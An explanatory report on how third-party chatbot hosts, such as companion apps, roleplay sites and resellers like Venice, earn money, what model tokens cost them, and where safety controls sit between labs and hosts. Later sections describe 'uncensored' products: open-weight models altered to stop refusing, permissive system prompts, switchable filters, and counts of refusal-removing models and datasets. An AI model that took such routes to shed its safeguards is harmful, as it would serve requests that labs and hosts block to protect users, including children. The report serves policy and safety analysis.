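# How the business models of third-party chatbot hosts shape the safety of frontier models

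## What is a third-party chatbot host, and who controls what it says?

A third-party chatbot host is a company or person that offers the public a chatbot running on a model that someone else trained. Hosts include companion apps, roleplay sites, coding tools, talking toys and services that resell many models at once. The lab is the company that trains the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek. Some labs keep their models closed, so outsiders can use them only through the lab or its authorised sellers. Others publish the model's parameters, or weights, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Many hosts don't own computers that can run a large model of either kind. Instead, they send text over a connection called an API and get text back, paying by the token, a unit a little shorter than a word.

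Several parties share control over what the chatbot says. The lab shapes the model's tendencies in training. The host decides who may use the product and writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users usually cannot see. Companies between the lab and the host decide what to log and what to block. A lab can test its model thoroughly and still know little about how it behaves in a host's app.

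### Kinds of host

Hosts differ mainly in who picks the model and who writes its instructions. The simplest kind, the wrapper, is mostly an interface and some instructions on top of a rented model. Chat & Ask AI, which claims more than 50 million users, lets them choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Even a simple wrapper can hold a great deal of private text. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that Chat & Ask AI's misconfigured storage gave a security researcher access to some 300 million messages from more than 25 million people. The files contained complete chat histories and the model each user had chosen.

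In a companion app the chatbot plays a friend, partner or fictional character. Character.AI, probably the best known, began by training its own models and later turned to open-weight ones, so it became a third-party host only over time. It saves users' chats, and its employees could in theory read them, according to Tech.co's *Does Character AI Save Chats, and Is Character AI Safe?*

JanitorAI is a roleplay site where users write characters for one another and can connect a model they choose. It ranked first among roleplay apps in OpenRouter's *Roleplay Rankings*. Duck.ai, run by the search company DuckDuckGo, resells models from several labs through one chat window. FoloToy's talking teddy bear Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025, and a child who talks to such a bear doesn't see a screen, model name or terms of service.

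The kinds overlap. JanitorAI has its own free model, and the site's *janitor+ Router* (2026) describes a newer service that resells other companies' models to subscribers by the token.

### The path of one message

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade in model output as a chain. Labs train models. Inference providers run them on their own computers and sell the output. Aggregators offer one connection to many models and providers. One company may do more than one of these jobs. Google, for example, trains models and also runs them for customers. The host is at the end of the chain and deals directly with the user.

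JanitorAI's *The Absolute Beginner's Guide to Using a Proxy with Janitor Part One* describes one such route. The user opens an account with OpenRouter, the largest aggregator, and copies a key, which works as a password. On JanitorAI, the user enters the key, OpenRouter's web address and the name of a model, in this case a version of DeepSeek's V3, and can then start chatting with a character.

Along with that line, each request includes the character's description, the user's own persona and the recent chat history, because the model needs them to reply, as the email company Atomic Mail explains in a review of JanitorAI's privacy. OpenRouter receives the request, matches the key to an account and forwards the text to an inference provider that runs the chosen model. The provider generates a reply, which returns through OpenRouter to JanitorAI and appears on the screen as the character's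 words.

When JanitorAI users pay for a model, the money bypasses the host. The model in the guide is free for 50 messages a day. For a paid model, the user buys credit from OpenRouter, which takes a 5.5 per cent fee on the purchase. JanitorAI also explains how to skip the aggregator and buy credit directly from DeepSeek. DeepSeek earns the price of a call only when it runs the model itself, since other providers can download the weights and sell the output. With a wrapper on a closed model, the user pays the host, and the host pays the lab or an authorised cloud company. Anthropic sells Claude through its own platform and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Demirer and colleagues note that a lab selling this way still controls the price and the terms of access.

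The host can read all of the text. OpenRouter handles all of it too, but by default stores only metadata, such as token counts and response times. It keeps content if the customer opts in, if its screening flags possible child sexual abuse material, or, for safety purposes, if the request goes to certain models. Inference providers set their own policies, which OpenRouter sorts into three tiers. Some providers don't routinely store text, some may keep it only to prevent abuse, and the rest keep it for a stated period and in some cases train on it. The lab sees the text if it runs the model or has arranged for access through a cloud company. When another company runs an open-weight model, the lab ordinarily doesn't see the text.

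A lab that does receive the text may still not know who wrote it. According to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*, a host can attach a code for each of its users, and OpenRouter passes on only a scrambled version. According to DuckDuckGo's *How does Duck.ai protect my privacy?*, DuckDuckGo strips out IP addresses and similar data, so requests reach OpenAI and Anthropic as if DuckDuckGo had written them. Two open-weight models on Duck.ai run in sealed hardware, called a "trusted execution environment", where even the inference provider cannot read the conversation.

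### Where safety measures can sit

The first layer is the model's training. Labs train models to refuse some requests and to handle others with care, and models keep these behaviors on any host until someone retrains them.

The lab also filters traffic that passes through its own systems. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. A customer organisation that repeatedly crosses the high thresholds gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it loses access to the model. OpenAI can also block one end user without blocking the others if the host labels each request with a stable user code, which OpenAI recommends but does not require. These individual blocks currently target suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, so they offer little protection against other harms, such as a companion character that encourages a user's dependence.

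The host controls the system prompt, which can limit a chatbot to homework help or instruct it to flirt. On JanitorAI, character creators write much of that text, and users can add a custom prompt.

Hosts can also filter what users send and what the model returns. The roleplay and story site DreamGen runs automated checks that may process private roleplays, normally without human review, according to its *Terms of Service & Privacy Policy FAQ*. Hosts don't have to build such filters themselves. Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026*, an account of a child-safety hackathon, describes two that OpenAI supplies. One is a hosted service that returns category flags and confidence scores for text and images. The other is gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that applies the host's written policy.

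The host is also responsible for age checks, because it deals directly with the user. JanitorAI's *Age Verification for Australia, Brazil, and the UK* calls the site's checks "a legal requirement — not a product choice", and JanitorAI has no plans to extend them to other countries.

| Layer | Who sets it | Closed model | Open-weight model run by another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Lab | Lab keeps control of the weights | Anyone can retrain the model |
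| Lab's filters | Lab | Cover traffic the lab serves, and cloud traffic where the lab arranges it | Absent |
| System prompt | Host, sometimes users | Lab can set rules and withdraw access | Lab has no access to withdraw |
| Host's filters | Host | Lab can require them by contract | Host decides, within the law |
| Age checks | Host | Lab can require them by contract | Host decides, within the law |

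A lab that releases a model's weights thus loses its own filters and its exclusive control over the training. It also loses the ability to enforce rules about the other three layers by threatening to suspend a host's account, because hosts can run the model without one. The lab can still attach a licence to the weights and police customers who buy the model from the lab itself. But those customers can switch to another seller, and Demirer and colleagues found some open-weight models on sale from more than 20 providers.

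Open-weight models now handle a good deal of traffic. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) puts their share of OpenRouter's tokens at about a third in late 2025, while Demirer and colleagues, using public data on the same platform, found that it stayed below 30 per cent. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund), published by the investment research firm Sacra, reports that Chinese open-weight models alone had passed half of OpenRouter's tokens by mid-2026. OpenRouter attracts customers who like to shop around, so the open-weight share across the whole market is probably lower.

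### Two meanings of safety

People who ask whether hosts make AI less safe may mean model-level safety or market-level safety. Model-level safety is how a particular lab's model behaves when people reach it through a host. Market-level safety is how much harm all chatbots do together, whichever models they run on. A lab directly influences model-level safety and is likely to be judged on it, but the public has more reason to care about market-level safety.

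Model-level safety and market-wide safety can move in opposite directions. Suppose a lab cuts off a host whose users hold Q conversations a month, with an average harm of a per conversation. A fraction s of those conversations continues on another model, with an average harm of b. The lab's own model now does Q × a less harm a month, so model-level safety improves. Harm across the market falls only if s × b is less than a. If the other model is twice as harmful, total harm from these conversations rises by 60 per cent when 80 per cent of them continue, and falls by 40 per cent when 30 per cent do.

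Nobody has good figures for a or b, and harm per conversation is a crude measure. The sum also leaves out deterrence, since a credible threat of a cut-off may lead a host to improve first, and other hosts may take note. Still, the sum shows that judging a cut-off requires knowing how many users follow the host to its new model and how much worse that model is.

### What gives a lab leverage

Leverage is a lab's power to change a host's conduct by threatening to limit or end the host's access to its model. A lab has leverage only if it can detect a breach, it is willing to act, and the host cannot easily replace the model.

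A lab's ability to detect misuse depends partly on how much text it keeps, because some misuse shows up only across several conversations. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of a user who asks about weaknesses in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and replies, for up to 30 days. Approved customers can opt for zero data retention, but they then take on responsibility for their users' compliance with OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's staff cannot review those customers' content, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Duck.ai has zero-retention agreements with its suppliers, as does the code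 editor Zed, though Zed's *AI Privacy* makes an exception for models whose labs insist on keeping data for safety.

Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and replies from its strongest models for at least 30 days by default, including when customers reach the models through a cloud company. Some eligible customers have a temporary exemption, but the real-time filters still apply to them. OpenAI has been testing automated systems that look for patterns across conversations and send the company a narrow safety signal without the underlying text.

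Even longer logs would miss some breaches. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which applies to both hosts and the end users of their products, requires consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI, either at the start of each session or in the product's interface. Interface notices and age checks do not pass through the API, so to find out whether a host has them, somebody at the lab has to open the app or rely on someone else who has.

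Willingness to enforce rules is harder to observe from outside, but strictness has clear drawbacks. In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic wrote that its retention rule would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not do the same. Enforcement can also harm users who did nothing wrong. OpenRouter warns that when a host sends no user codes, all its users share one identity upstream, and a block triggered by one of them can affect the host's whole account.

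The third condition varies widely between hosts. A JanitorAI user can change models by editing one line in a settings menu, and Chat & Ask AI already offers models from three competing labs. A host may also keep the same closed model and change only the seller. When the Anthropic setting in OpenRouter's *Zero Data Retention* is switched on, requests avoid Anthropic's own servers but can still reach Claude through Amazon or Google. A lab that wants to shut out a host entirely therefore needs every authorised seller to cut it off. The condition also depends on what the host's customers use the model for. Demirer and colleagues found that programming relies on models close to the frontier, while much less capable models dominate roleplay. A coding tool that lost the best model would probably get worse immediately, whereas a roleplay site might have several adequate substitutes.

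## How do hosts make money, and what does a conversation cost them?

Most hosts collect small fixed fees from a minority of their users, but pay for every message any user sends. This limits which models a host can afford to rent. It also makes heavy users expensive, unless the host charges by use or sells advertising.

### Sources of income

Many hosts sell subscriptions on top of a free service. Chatting on Character.AI is free, and its c.ai+ plan cost $9.99 a month in 2025, according to Sacra's company profile, *Character.AI*. Subscribers got faster replies, priority at busy times and voice calls.

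A limit on free messages gives users a reason to subscribe. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes Seewa AI, a companion site that Noé Campo built alone in three weeks. Seewa AI allows 10 free messages a day and sells subscriptions at $12.49 and $24.99 a month. "The game is to restrict as much free usage as possible," Campo said. Users can design a character's looks for free but hit a paywall when they click "create". HereHaven, another small companion site, gives everyone unlimited messages and charges for longer replies, more personas and several chats at once with the same character.

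Some hosts sell an in-app currency. On Talkie, a companion app from the Chinese lab MiniMax, users buy credits and spend them on virtual items, so a keen user can spend more than the price of a subscription. Talkie also earns money when users view or click on ads. Character.AI has sold space in its social feed to brands such as Yelp and Webtoon.

Resellers earn the difference between what they pay for tokens and what they charge. OpenRouter charges a 5.5 per cent fee, so it takes in $5.50 when a customer buys $100 of credit. Because customers pay for each token, heavy users bring in more money. A wrapper that charges a flat monthly fee makes more from light users, since it keeps whatever part of the fee it doesn't spend on their tokens.

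A host can also avoid paying for tokens by having users supply their own models. JanitorAI users can connect a model and pay for it themselves, and the roleplay platform OpenCharacter also let users bring their own. Such a host gives up the margin from reselling model access, but it can add users without owing a lab more money.

### What the accounts show

Few hosts publish accounts, but MiniMax had to break down its income when it listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. In the first nine months of 2025, it earned $18.75 million from Talkie and its Chinese twin, Xingye. Advertising brought in $11.19 million of that, subscriptions $6.60 million and credits $0.96 million. The two apps averaged 20.1 million monthly users. About 1.39 million users paid at least once, and they spent about $5 each over the nine months. At most 7 per cent of users therefore paid in a typical month.

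MiniMax both runs Talkie and trains the model behind it, so it doesn't pay another lab's markup, but it was still hard to cover the app's computing costs. *Financial Information*, a chapter of MiniMax's listing document, reports that inference, or running the models for users, made up 93 per cent of the company's cost of sales in the first nine months of 2025. In the same months of 2024, Talkie and Xingye brought in all of MiniMax's consumer revenue, which was $13.5 million against $16.7 million in direct costs, in unaudited figures. MiniMax also spent $52.1 million on promotion in that period.

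A year later the consumer business had a gross margin of 4.7 per cent, but by then it included a popular video generator, so Talkie's own margin is unknown. MiniMax's other business, which mostly sells model access to developers and companies, had a gross margin of 69.4 per cent. If that margin is typical of its API sales, a host renting from MiniMax pays more than three times what MiniMax spends to serve it. This estimate is rough because the business also includes licences and custom work.

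MiniMax has since come to depend less on consumers, whose share of its revenue fell from 67 per cent in 2025 (MiniMax, *Annual Report 2025*, 2026) to 37 per cent in the first half of 2026 (MiniMax, *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*, 2026).

The figures for Character.AI and Replika are outside estimates. Sacra put Character.AI's revenue at an annual rate of $30 million in July 2025, or about $2.5 million a month. If all of it had come from subscriptions at the full monthly price, Character.AI would have had about 250,000 subscribers, a little over 1 per cent of the 20 million monthly users it reported in early 2024. Sacra also writes that the company spends "millions of dollars" a month on inference, which may be most of its revenue, or more than all of it. These estimates largely predate November 2025, when Character.AI began removing open-ended chat for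 users under 18.

Sacra estimates that Replika, which relies on subscriptions, made $24–30 million a year from about 2 million monthly users. That is about as much as Character.AI made from ten times as many users.

| Host | Users | Revenue | Revenue per user per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 20 million a month (early 2024) | $30 million a year (mid-2025 rate) | About $0.13 |
| Replika | 2 million a month | $24–30 million a year | $1.00–1.25 |
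| Talkie and Xingye | 20.1 million a month | $18.75 million in nine months | About $0.10 |
| Seewa AI | Nearly 400 in total | About $100 a month | About $0.25 |

The figures in the last column are approximate, because the Character.AI row combines data from different years and Seewa AI's user count may include people who have left. Still, two very large free services both have revenue of 10 to 13 cents per user per month, one based on estimated revenue and the other on published accounts.

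### Why estimates of the market disagree

Appfigures, which estimates app-store sales, put sales of companion apps worldwide at $82 million in the first half of 2025, and sales of 214 adult and romantic apps at $162.8 million in the first half of 2026. The market may well have grown, but comparing these figures doesn't show by how much, because they cover different sets of apps.

App-store data also leave out a lot of income. They exclude advertising, which was 60 per cent of Talkie's revenue, so they would have shown at most $7.6 million of its $18.75 million. They also exclude payments made on websites, so Seewa AI would not appear at all. Sexually explicit services often sell through the web because the app stores restrict them.

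At the other extreme, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reports an estimate by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that the UK's companion sector alone made about £1.3 billion in 2024. That is about $1.7 billion, ten times the annual rate implied by Appfigures' worldwide count for early 2025 and roughly twenty times the combined worldwide revenue of Character.AI, Replika and Talkie.

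Web sales and advertising probably can't close a gap that large. A linked analysis of 110 companion sites found 46–91 million visits a month from the UK. At that rate, £1.3 billion would require revenue of £1.20–£2.40 per visit, while Talkie earns about 10 cents per user per month. This check is crude because the visits exclude app use, but either the institute's estimate covers a much broader sector than companion apps as defined here, or it is too high. Individual companies' accounts are a better guide to what a host can spend on a model.

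### What a message costs

A lab charges a host for the text the model reads, called input, and the text it writes, called output. The cost of a reply is:

input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Labs quote prices per million tokens. An output token usually costs about five times as much as an input token, but input often makes up most of the host's bill because the host resends its standing instructions and the earlier conversation with every new message.

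Suppose the standing instructions take 1,000 tokens, each user message 50 and each reply 250. The first request contains 1,050 input tokens. Each later request also includes the previous message and reply, which add 300 tokens, so the eleventh contains 4,050. After 40 user messages, the host has paid for 276,000 tokens of input and only 10,000 of output. Doubling the length of a conversation roughly quadruples the cost of resending its history.

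Hosts therefore limit how much history they send, which is one reason companions forget things. If a user sends 900 messages a month, or 30 a day, and each uses 4,000 input tokens and 250 output tokens, the monthly total is 3.6 million input tokens and 225,000 output tokens.

At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the host pays $10.80 for input and $3.38 for output, a total of $14.18. That is more than the $12.49 Seewa AI charges for its cheaper plan. At $0.30 and $1.20 per million, the same messages cost $1.35, and the host keeps $11.14 of the $12.49.

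If the user subscribes through an app store that takes 30 per cent, the host receives only $8.74. It then loses $5.43 a month with the expensive model and keeps $7.39 with the cheap one, before other expenses such as staff and marketing. Many hosts pay less than 30 per cent, because web payments avoid the stores and some developers qualify for lower rates. In the first nine months of 2024, MiniMax paid platform commissions equal to about 16 per cent of what Talkie's users spent.

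If the subscriber sends eight times as many messages, the expensive model costs $113.40 a month. Even the cheap one costs $10.80, so the host loses about $2. Some users are this active. Minh Luong, OpenCharacter's developer, told the Bureau that its average user spent about half an hour a day on the platform, while the top 1 per cent spent three to four hours.

### Current prices and the effect of caching

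Anthropic still lists the example's prices of $3 and $15 for Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed the newer Sonnet 5.5 at $2 and $10, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Sol at the same prices. The labs' top models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, each cost $8 and $40. At the low end, Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna each cost $0.10 and $0.50.

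DeepSeek cut its prices in September 2026. Its V4.1 Flash costs 1 renminbi per million input tokens and 4 per million output tokens, and twice that at peak hours, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026). Just before the cut, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed one weekday peak as 01:00–04:00 UTC, which is evening in the eastern United States. A companion host with many American users might therefore pay the higher rate when those users have time to chat.

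All three labs also offer caching, which means they keep a processed copy of text they have already read and charge much less when the next request begins with the same text. OpenAI adds a third term to the cost formula for cached input, which has its own rate. On Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol, reading cached text costs $0.10 per million tokens, a twentieth of the normal input price. Initially storing the text costs $2.50 per million, a quarter more than the normal price.

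How much a host saves through caching depends on how quickly users reply. Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes, so the host gets the discount only if the user replies within that time. Hosts can instead pay Anthropic twice the normal input price to store text for an hour.

Suppose the user with 900 messages a month chats in three sittings a day and sends ten messages in quick succession in each. The host caches all 4,000 input tokens at the start of a sitting. For each of the other nine messages, it reads 3,500 tokens from the cache and stores 500 new ones. On Sonnet 5.5, this cuts the monthly bill from $9.45 to $4.45, about half of which is for output. If the user always waited so long between messages that the cache expired, the host would pay to store every input token and never read any back. The bill would then be $11.25, more than it would be without caching.

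The table applies the same pattern to other models. It uses DeepSeek's peak prices, converted at seven renminbi to the dollar, and the shorter of OpenAI's two cache lifetimes (30 minutes).

| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | 900 messages, no caching | 900 messages, with caching | 7,200 messages, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $37.80 | $17.78 | $142.27 |
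| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $37.80 | $17.22 | $137.74 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $18.90 | $8.89 | $71.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $9.45 | $4.45 | $35.57 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (peak) | About $0.29 / $1.14 | $1.29 | $0.49 | $3.94 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.47 | $0.24 | $1.89 |

These savings are somewhat overstated. The cached copy helps only up to the point where the new request first differs from the old one. A host that drops the oldest message every time it adds a new one changes the history near its start, so it loses the discount on nearly all of it. If only 1,000 tokens of standing instructions stay the same, the bill on Sonnet 5.5 falls to $7.74 at best. Hosts can avoid most of this loss by letting the history grow for a while and then cutting a large block at once.

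The table also leaves out the cost of reasoning. Many current models write out reasoning before they reply, and labs bill it as output even if the user never sees it. DeepSeek's V4 models reasoned this way by default. If Sonnet 5.5 wrote 750 tokens of reasoning before each reply, the monthly output bill would rise from $2.25 to $9.00. A host that sells casual conversation therefore has a good reason to turn reasoning off.

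Prices can also change quickly. On 10 September 2026, DeepSeek (2026) announced that from 14 September it would send all V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash, at the lower price. At off-peak rates and without caching, the host's bill for the example user fell from $2.82 a month to about $0.64. But the host's users also got a different model, whether or not they liked how it wrote.

### Which models and users a host can afford

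A host that keeps $8.74 from a subscription can buy about 15 messages a day from Claude Fable 5.2, with caching. The same money buys about 59 a day from Sonnet 5.5 and about 1,100 from Haiku 5.5. A companion host could therefore put an ordinary subscriber on a mid-priced model and still make some money, but it could hardly offer unlimited chat with a top model at that price.

If heavy users were no more likely than others to subscribe, they would add little to the host's average bill per subscriber. When one subscriber in a hundred sends eight times the normal number of messages, the average rises by only 7 per cent. But people who chat for hours are probably the most likely to hit a free limit and subscribe. If they make up a third of subscribers, the average bill more than triples. On Sonnet 5.5 with caching, it comes to $14.82, well above the $8.74 the host receives, while on Haiku 5.5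 it is still only $0.79.

Free users can cost a host more than its subscribers do. Seewa AI's revenue of about $100 a month implies at most eight subscribers among nearly 400 users, or 2 per cent. Each subscription would then have to cover 49 free users. If all 49 used their 10 messages a day, with inputs as long as those in the example and no caching, they would cost $154 a month on Sonnet 5.5 and $7.72 on Haiku 5.5. Even on Haiku 5.5, the host would have only about a dollar of the subscription left to pay for the subscriber's own messages.

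Most free users don't come close to their limit. Seewa AI had handled only about 5,000 messages when Campo spoke to the Bureau. If those messages were as long as the example's, they would have cost about $2.60 in total on Haiku 5.5 or $52.50 on Sonnet 5.5. So one person can start a chatbot site for very little money, and the choice of model becomes pressing only if the site grows.

Hosts that rely on advertising have far less to spend. Talkie's ads brought in about six cents per user per month. With caching, that would buy roughly 235 messages from Haiku 5.5, or about 12 from Sonnet 5.5. If a host had Haiku 5.5 screen each of the 900 exchanges for safety, reading 1,000 tokens and returning a ten-token verdict, it would cost about nine cents a month. That is 1 per cent of what the host keeps from a subscriber, but nearly all of what Talkie earns from an average user, although that user may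 well send fewer messages.

Coding tools can spend much more. In Anthropic's example, an hour-long coding session on Opus 5.5 costs $0.58, including a small charge for running time. That is a small sum for a programmer's employer, but it is more than Talkie earns from an average user in five months. This helps explain why, as Demirer and colleagues found, programming customers pay for models close to the frontier while roleplay customers mostly don't.

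Price alone doesn't push companion hosts towards open-weight models, however. On this pattern of use, the closed models Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna cost no more than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash bought from DeepSeek. Another provider may sell an open-weight model for less, and a host with 20 million users has reason to care about even a small saving per user. But the difference is trivial for a small host that charges $12.49 a month. If such a host still prefers an open-weight model, it probably has another reason, such as how the model writes or what it will write about.

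## What does a customer buy when a host sells an uncensored model?

Hosts sell three kinds of product as "uncensored". Some offer an open-weight model altered to rarely refuse requests. Some put a permissive system prompt on an ordinary model. Others let customers switch off the host's own filter, which doesn't change the model. Hosts don't have the weights of closed models, so none of these products changes the behaviour that GPT or Claude learned in training.

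Venice.ai sells all three. Erik Voorhees, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, and Jesse Proudman founded the company in 2024. It raised $65 million at a valuation of $1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026). Venice's *Models*, a catalogue from November 2026, lists GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and several of Google's Gemini 4 models alongside uncensored ones. One of Venice's help pages is out of date and still describes all its models as open-source.

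### Altered models, permissive prompts and filter switches

Venice commissioned an altered model from an independent developer, who started from a fairly small model by the French lab Mistral, according to *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by the AI security company 10a Labs. Venice introduced the result in its *Change Log* (2025) as its "most uncensored model ever".

The aggregator OpenRouter advertised in *New Privacy-Focused Provider Drop* that this model refused only 2.2 per cent of requests, against 71 per cent for Claude and 64 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. These are a seller's figures from 2025, and the requests can't have been typical of what people ask, since Claude refused 71 per cent of them. The "uncensored" label also doesn't guarantee that a model will answer everything. Sokhansanj (2025), as summarised by 10a Labs, found that uncensored models complied with 74.1 per cent of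 unsafe requests.

The permissive prompt is simpler. By default, Venice adds its own system prompts to API requests, ahead of the developer's instructions. Venice's *Introduction*, a guide for developers, gives the purpose as "uncensored and natural model responses". Developers can switch these prompts off. A prompt can make a model more likely to swear or play a villain, but only as far as the model's training allows. Venice acknowledges on its help page that each publisher has trained its model with "its own rules and boundaries".

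A host's standing instructions can also forbid some content. In *"Removing the system prompt" does not completely remove venice.ai's system prompt*, an undated post on Venice's feedback board, a user complained that Venice's instructions barred sexual content involving minors and requests that incite violence. Venice advertises its API as free of restrictive content policies, but the API flags material that breaks Venice's rules.

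A host's filter normally works outside the model. The text game AI Dungeon, for example, sends each reply to another company, Hive, for a safety score before deciding whether to show it. Switching off such a filter lets the player see more of what the model writes but doesn't change how the model writes.

Only customers on a paid plan can turn off Venice's Mature Filter, according to the company's *How do I disable the Mature Filter?*. The filter seems to have little effect on text. AirDroid, which sells parental-control software, reports in *Is Venice AI Safe?* that its reviewer couldn't turn the filter off on a free account but could still have sexual conversations. A separate parental setting, protected by a four-digit code, hides adult characters and screens generated images.

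| Product | What the host changes | Can the host apply it to a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Altered model | The weights | No |
| Permissive prompt | The standing instructions | Yes, but the lab's training and filters still apply |
| Filter switch | Which messages or images the user can see | Yes, but the lab's training and filters still apply |

A lab's filters can also limit what the host offers. In *Why am i still seeing "Content blocked?"*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer had set every Gemini safety setting to block nothing but still had content blocked. The reply was that customers cannot turn off some of the underlying filters.

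Even so, a closed model may seem freer on a host than in the lab's own app. Feldmann and Gosain (2026) sent sensitive statements to ChatGPT and Gemini through both the API and the labs' websites, then had people and other models judge the replies. The websites moderated more strictly than the API. Someone who switches from ChatGPT to an OpenAI model on Venice might therefore get fewer refusals and credit Venice, although nobody has altered the model.

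### What Venice charges

OpenRouter's *Venice* lists Venice Uncensored at $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.90 per million output tokens. modelcompare.dev's *venice* (2026), a price tracker, lists a roleplay version at $0.50 and $2.00 as of 28 September. The table applies some of Venice's prices, without caching, to the earlier example of a user who sends 900 messages a month.

| Model on Venice | Type | Input / output price per million tokens | Monthly cost |
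|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Closed | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.47 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash Uncensored | Altered | $0.165 / $0.55 | $0.72 |
| Venice Uncensored | Altered | $0.20 / $0.90 | $0.92 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (1017) | Ordinary open-weight | $0.30 / $1.20 | $1.35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Uncensored | Altered | $0.33 / $1.32 | $1.49 |
| Venice Role Play Uncensored | Sold as uncensored | $0.50 / $2.00 | $2.25 |
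| Aion 3.5 | Roleplay specialist | $3.75 / $7.50 | $15.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | $8 / $40 | $37.80 |

The two DeepSeek rows come closest to showing the price of removing refusals. The uncensored version costs 10 per cent more than the ordinary one, or about 14 cents a month for this user. Some sellers charge more. Venice also carries a specialist company's unrestricted version of V4.1 Flash at $1.25 for input and $2.50 for output, roughly four times and twice the ordinary prices.

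Companies can charge much more for models they build for storytelling. Aion 3.5, which its maker sells for roleplay, costs the example user about ten times as much as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Uncensored. List prices don't show how many people pay them, but they suggest that a model without refusals costs little to supply and that customers will pay more for good fiction. A customer who picks Venice Uncensored over Claude Haiku 5.5 pays about twice as much, presumably for what the model will write or for privacy.

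Venice sells the current OpenAI and Anthropic models at the labs' list prices. It makes nothing on those sales unless it gets a discount, so it may offer them mainly to attract customers who then buy something else.

Most of the profit from ordinary subscribers probably comes from cheaper models. A copy of Venice's pricing page lists four plans:

| Plan | Monthly price | Text chat | Monthly credit for premium models and other extras |
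|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 10 prompts a day | None |
| Pro | $18 | Unlimited | $1 |
| Pro Plus | $68 | Unlimited | $75 |
| Max | $200 | Unlimited | $225 |

Venice can afford to offer unlimited chat because the offer covers only its cheaper models. A Pro subscription costs $18, and a subscriber would have to send nearly 600 messages a day, each as long as the example's, to use that much of Venice Uncensored at the API price. The leading closed models cost extra credits, and the $1 of credit included with Pro would buy about 24 messages from Claude Fable 5.2 at API prices.

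The larger plans, by contrast, include credit worth more than their price. If every Pro Plus subscriber spent all $75 on closed models at list price, Venice would lose $7 on each. It must rely on discounts, unspent credit, or customers who choose something cheaper to supply. *All Venice AI Plans & Pricing*, from CostBench, another price tracker, lists the same free limits and top price of $200.

Some subscribers care little about refusals. In *New Subscription Tier*, a Pro subscriber told Venice that they had joined because they didn't want to give their payment details to Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI. They mostly used Claude and Grok, and bought extra credits to do so. Venice's revenue is therefore a poor measure of demand for uncensored models.

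### What other hosts charge for

Venice lifts its filter only for paying customers, but companion sites often charge for something else. According to *How do I turn off the Safety setting?* from melting, a character-chat app, users unlock sensitive conversations by verifying their identity. The small companion sites Seewa AI and HereHaven charge mainly for quantity and extra features.

| Host | What the user provides | What the user gets |
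|---|---|---|
| Venice | $18 a month | Control of the Mature Filter, unlimited text chat |
| melting | Proof of identity | Characters with sensitive content |
| Seewa AI | $12.49 or $24.99 a month | More messages |
| HereHaven | A subscription | Longer replies, more personas, several chats at once |
| OpenCharacter | A model of the user's choice | Whatever that model will write |

OpenCharacter could benefit from uncensored models without selling them, because it let users connect models that its developer, Minh Luong, said would "pretty much say anything". Luong told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that most chats were romantic or sexual and that users were "on the younger side", but the site collected no data on their ages.

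With an identity check such as melting's, a host loses some users but can keep children out. A paid switch earns money but does less to keep them out, because a payment shows little about who is using the account. Venice customers who buy model access through its API can pay from a cryptocurrency wallet without opening an account. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a roleplay app with his wife, told the Bureau that stronger age checks would only drive users away.

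### How many altered models exist

10a Labs tried to count the uncensored models on a large public site where people share models. It searched by keyword in English, Chinese and Japanese, and reviewed everything 15 prolific accounts had published. It found 17,727 candidates from January 2024 to early March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted them and rejected about 30 per cent as false matches.

Of the remaining 12,360 uploads, 3,471 were original uncensored models, 8,164 were repackaged copies, 547 were blends of several models, and 178 were datasets for removing refusals. About 89 originals appeared each month until November 2025, then about 338 a month after new software made them easier to produce.

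About 57 per cent of the uploads derived from Western models and 38 per cent from Chinese ones. The Chinese share of new uploads rose from 1 per cent in early 2024 to 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, then settled at a little under half. 10a Labs attribute this mainly to the wide use of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models rather than to any preference for Chinese models.

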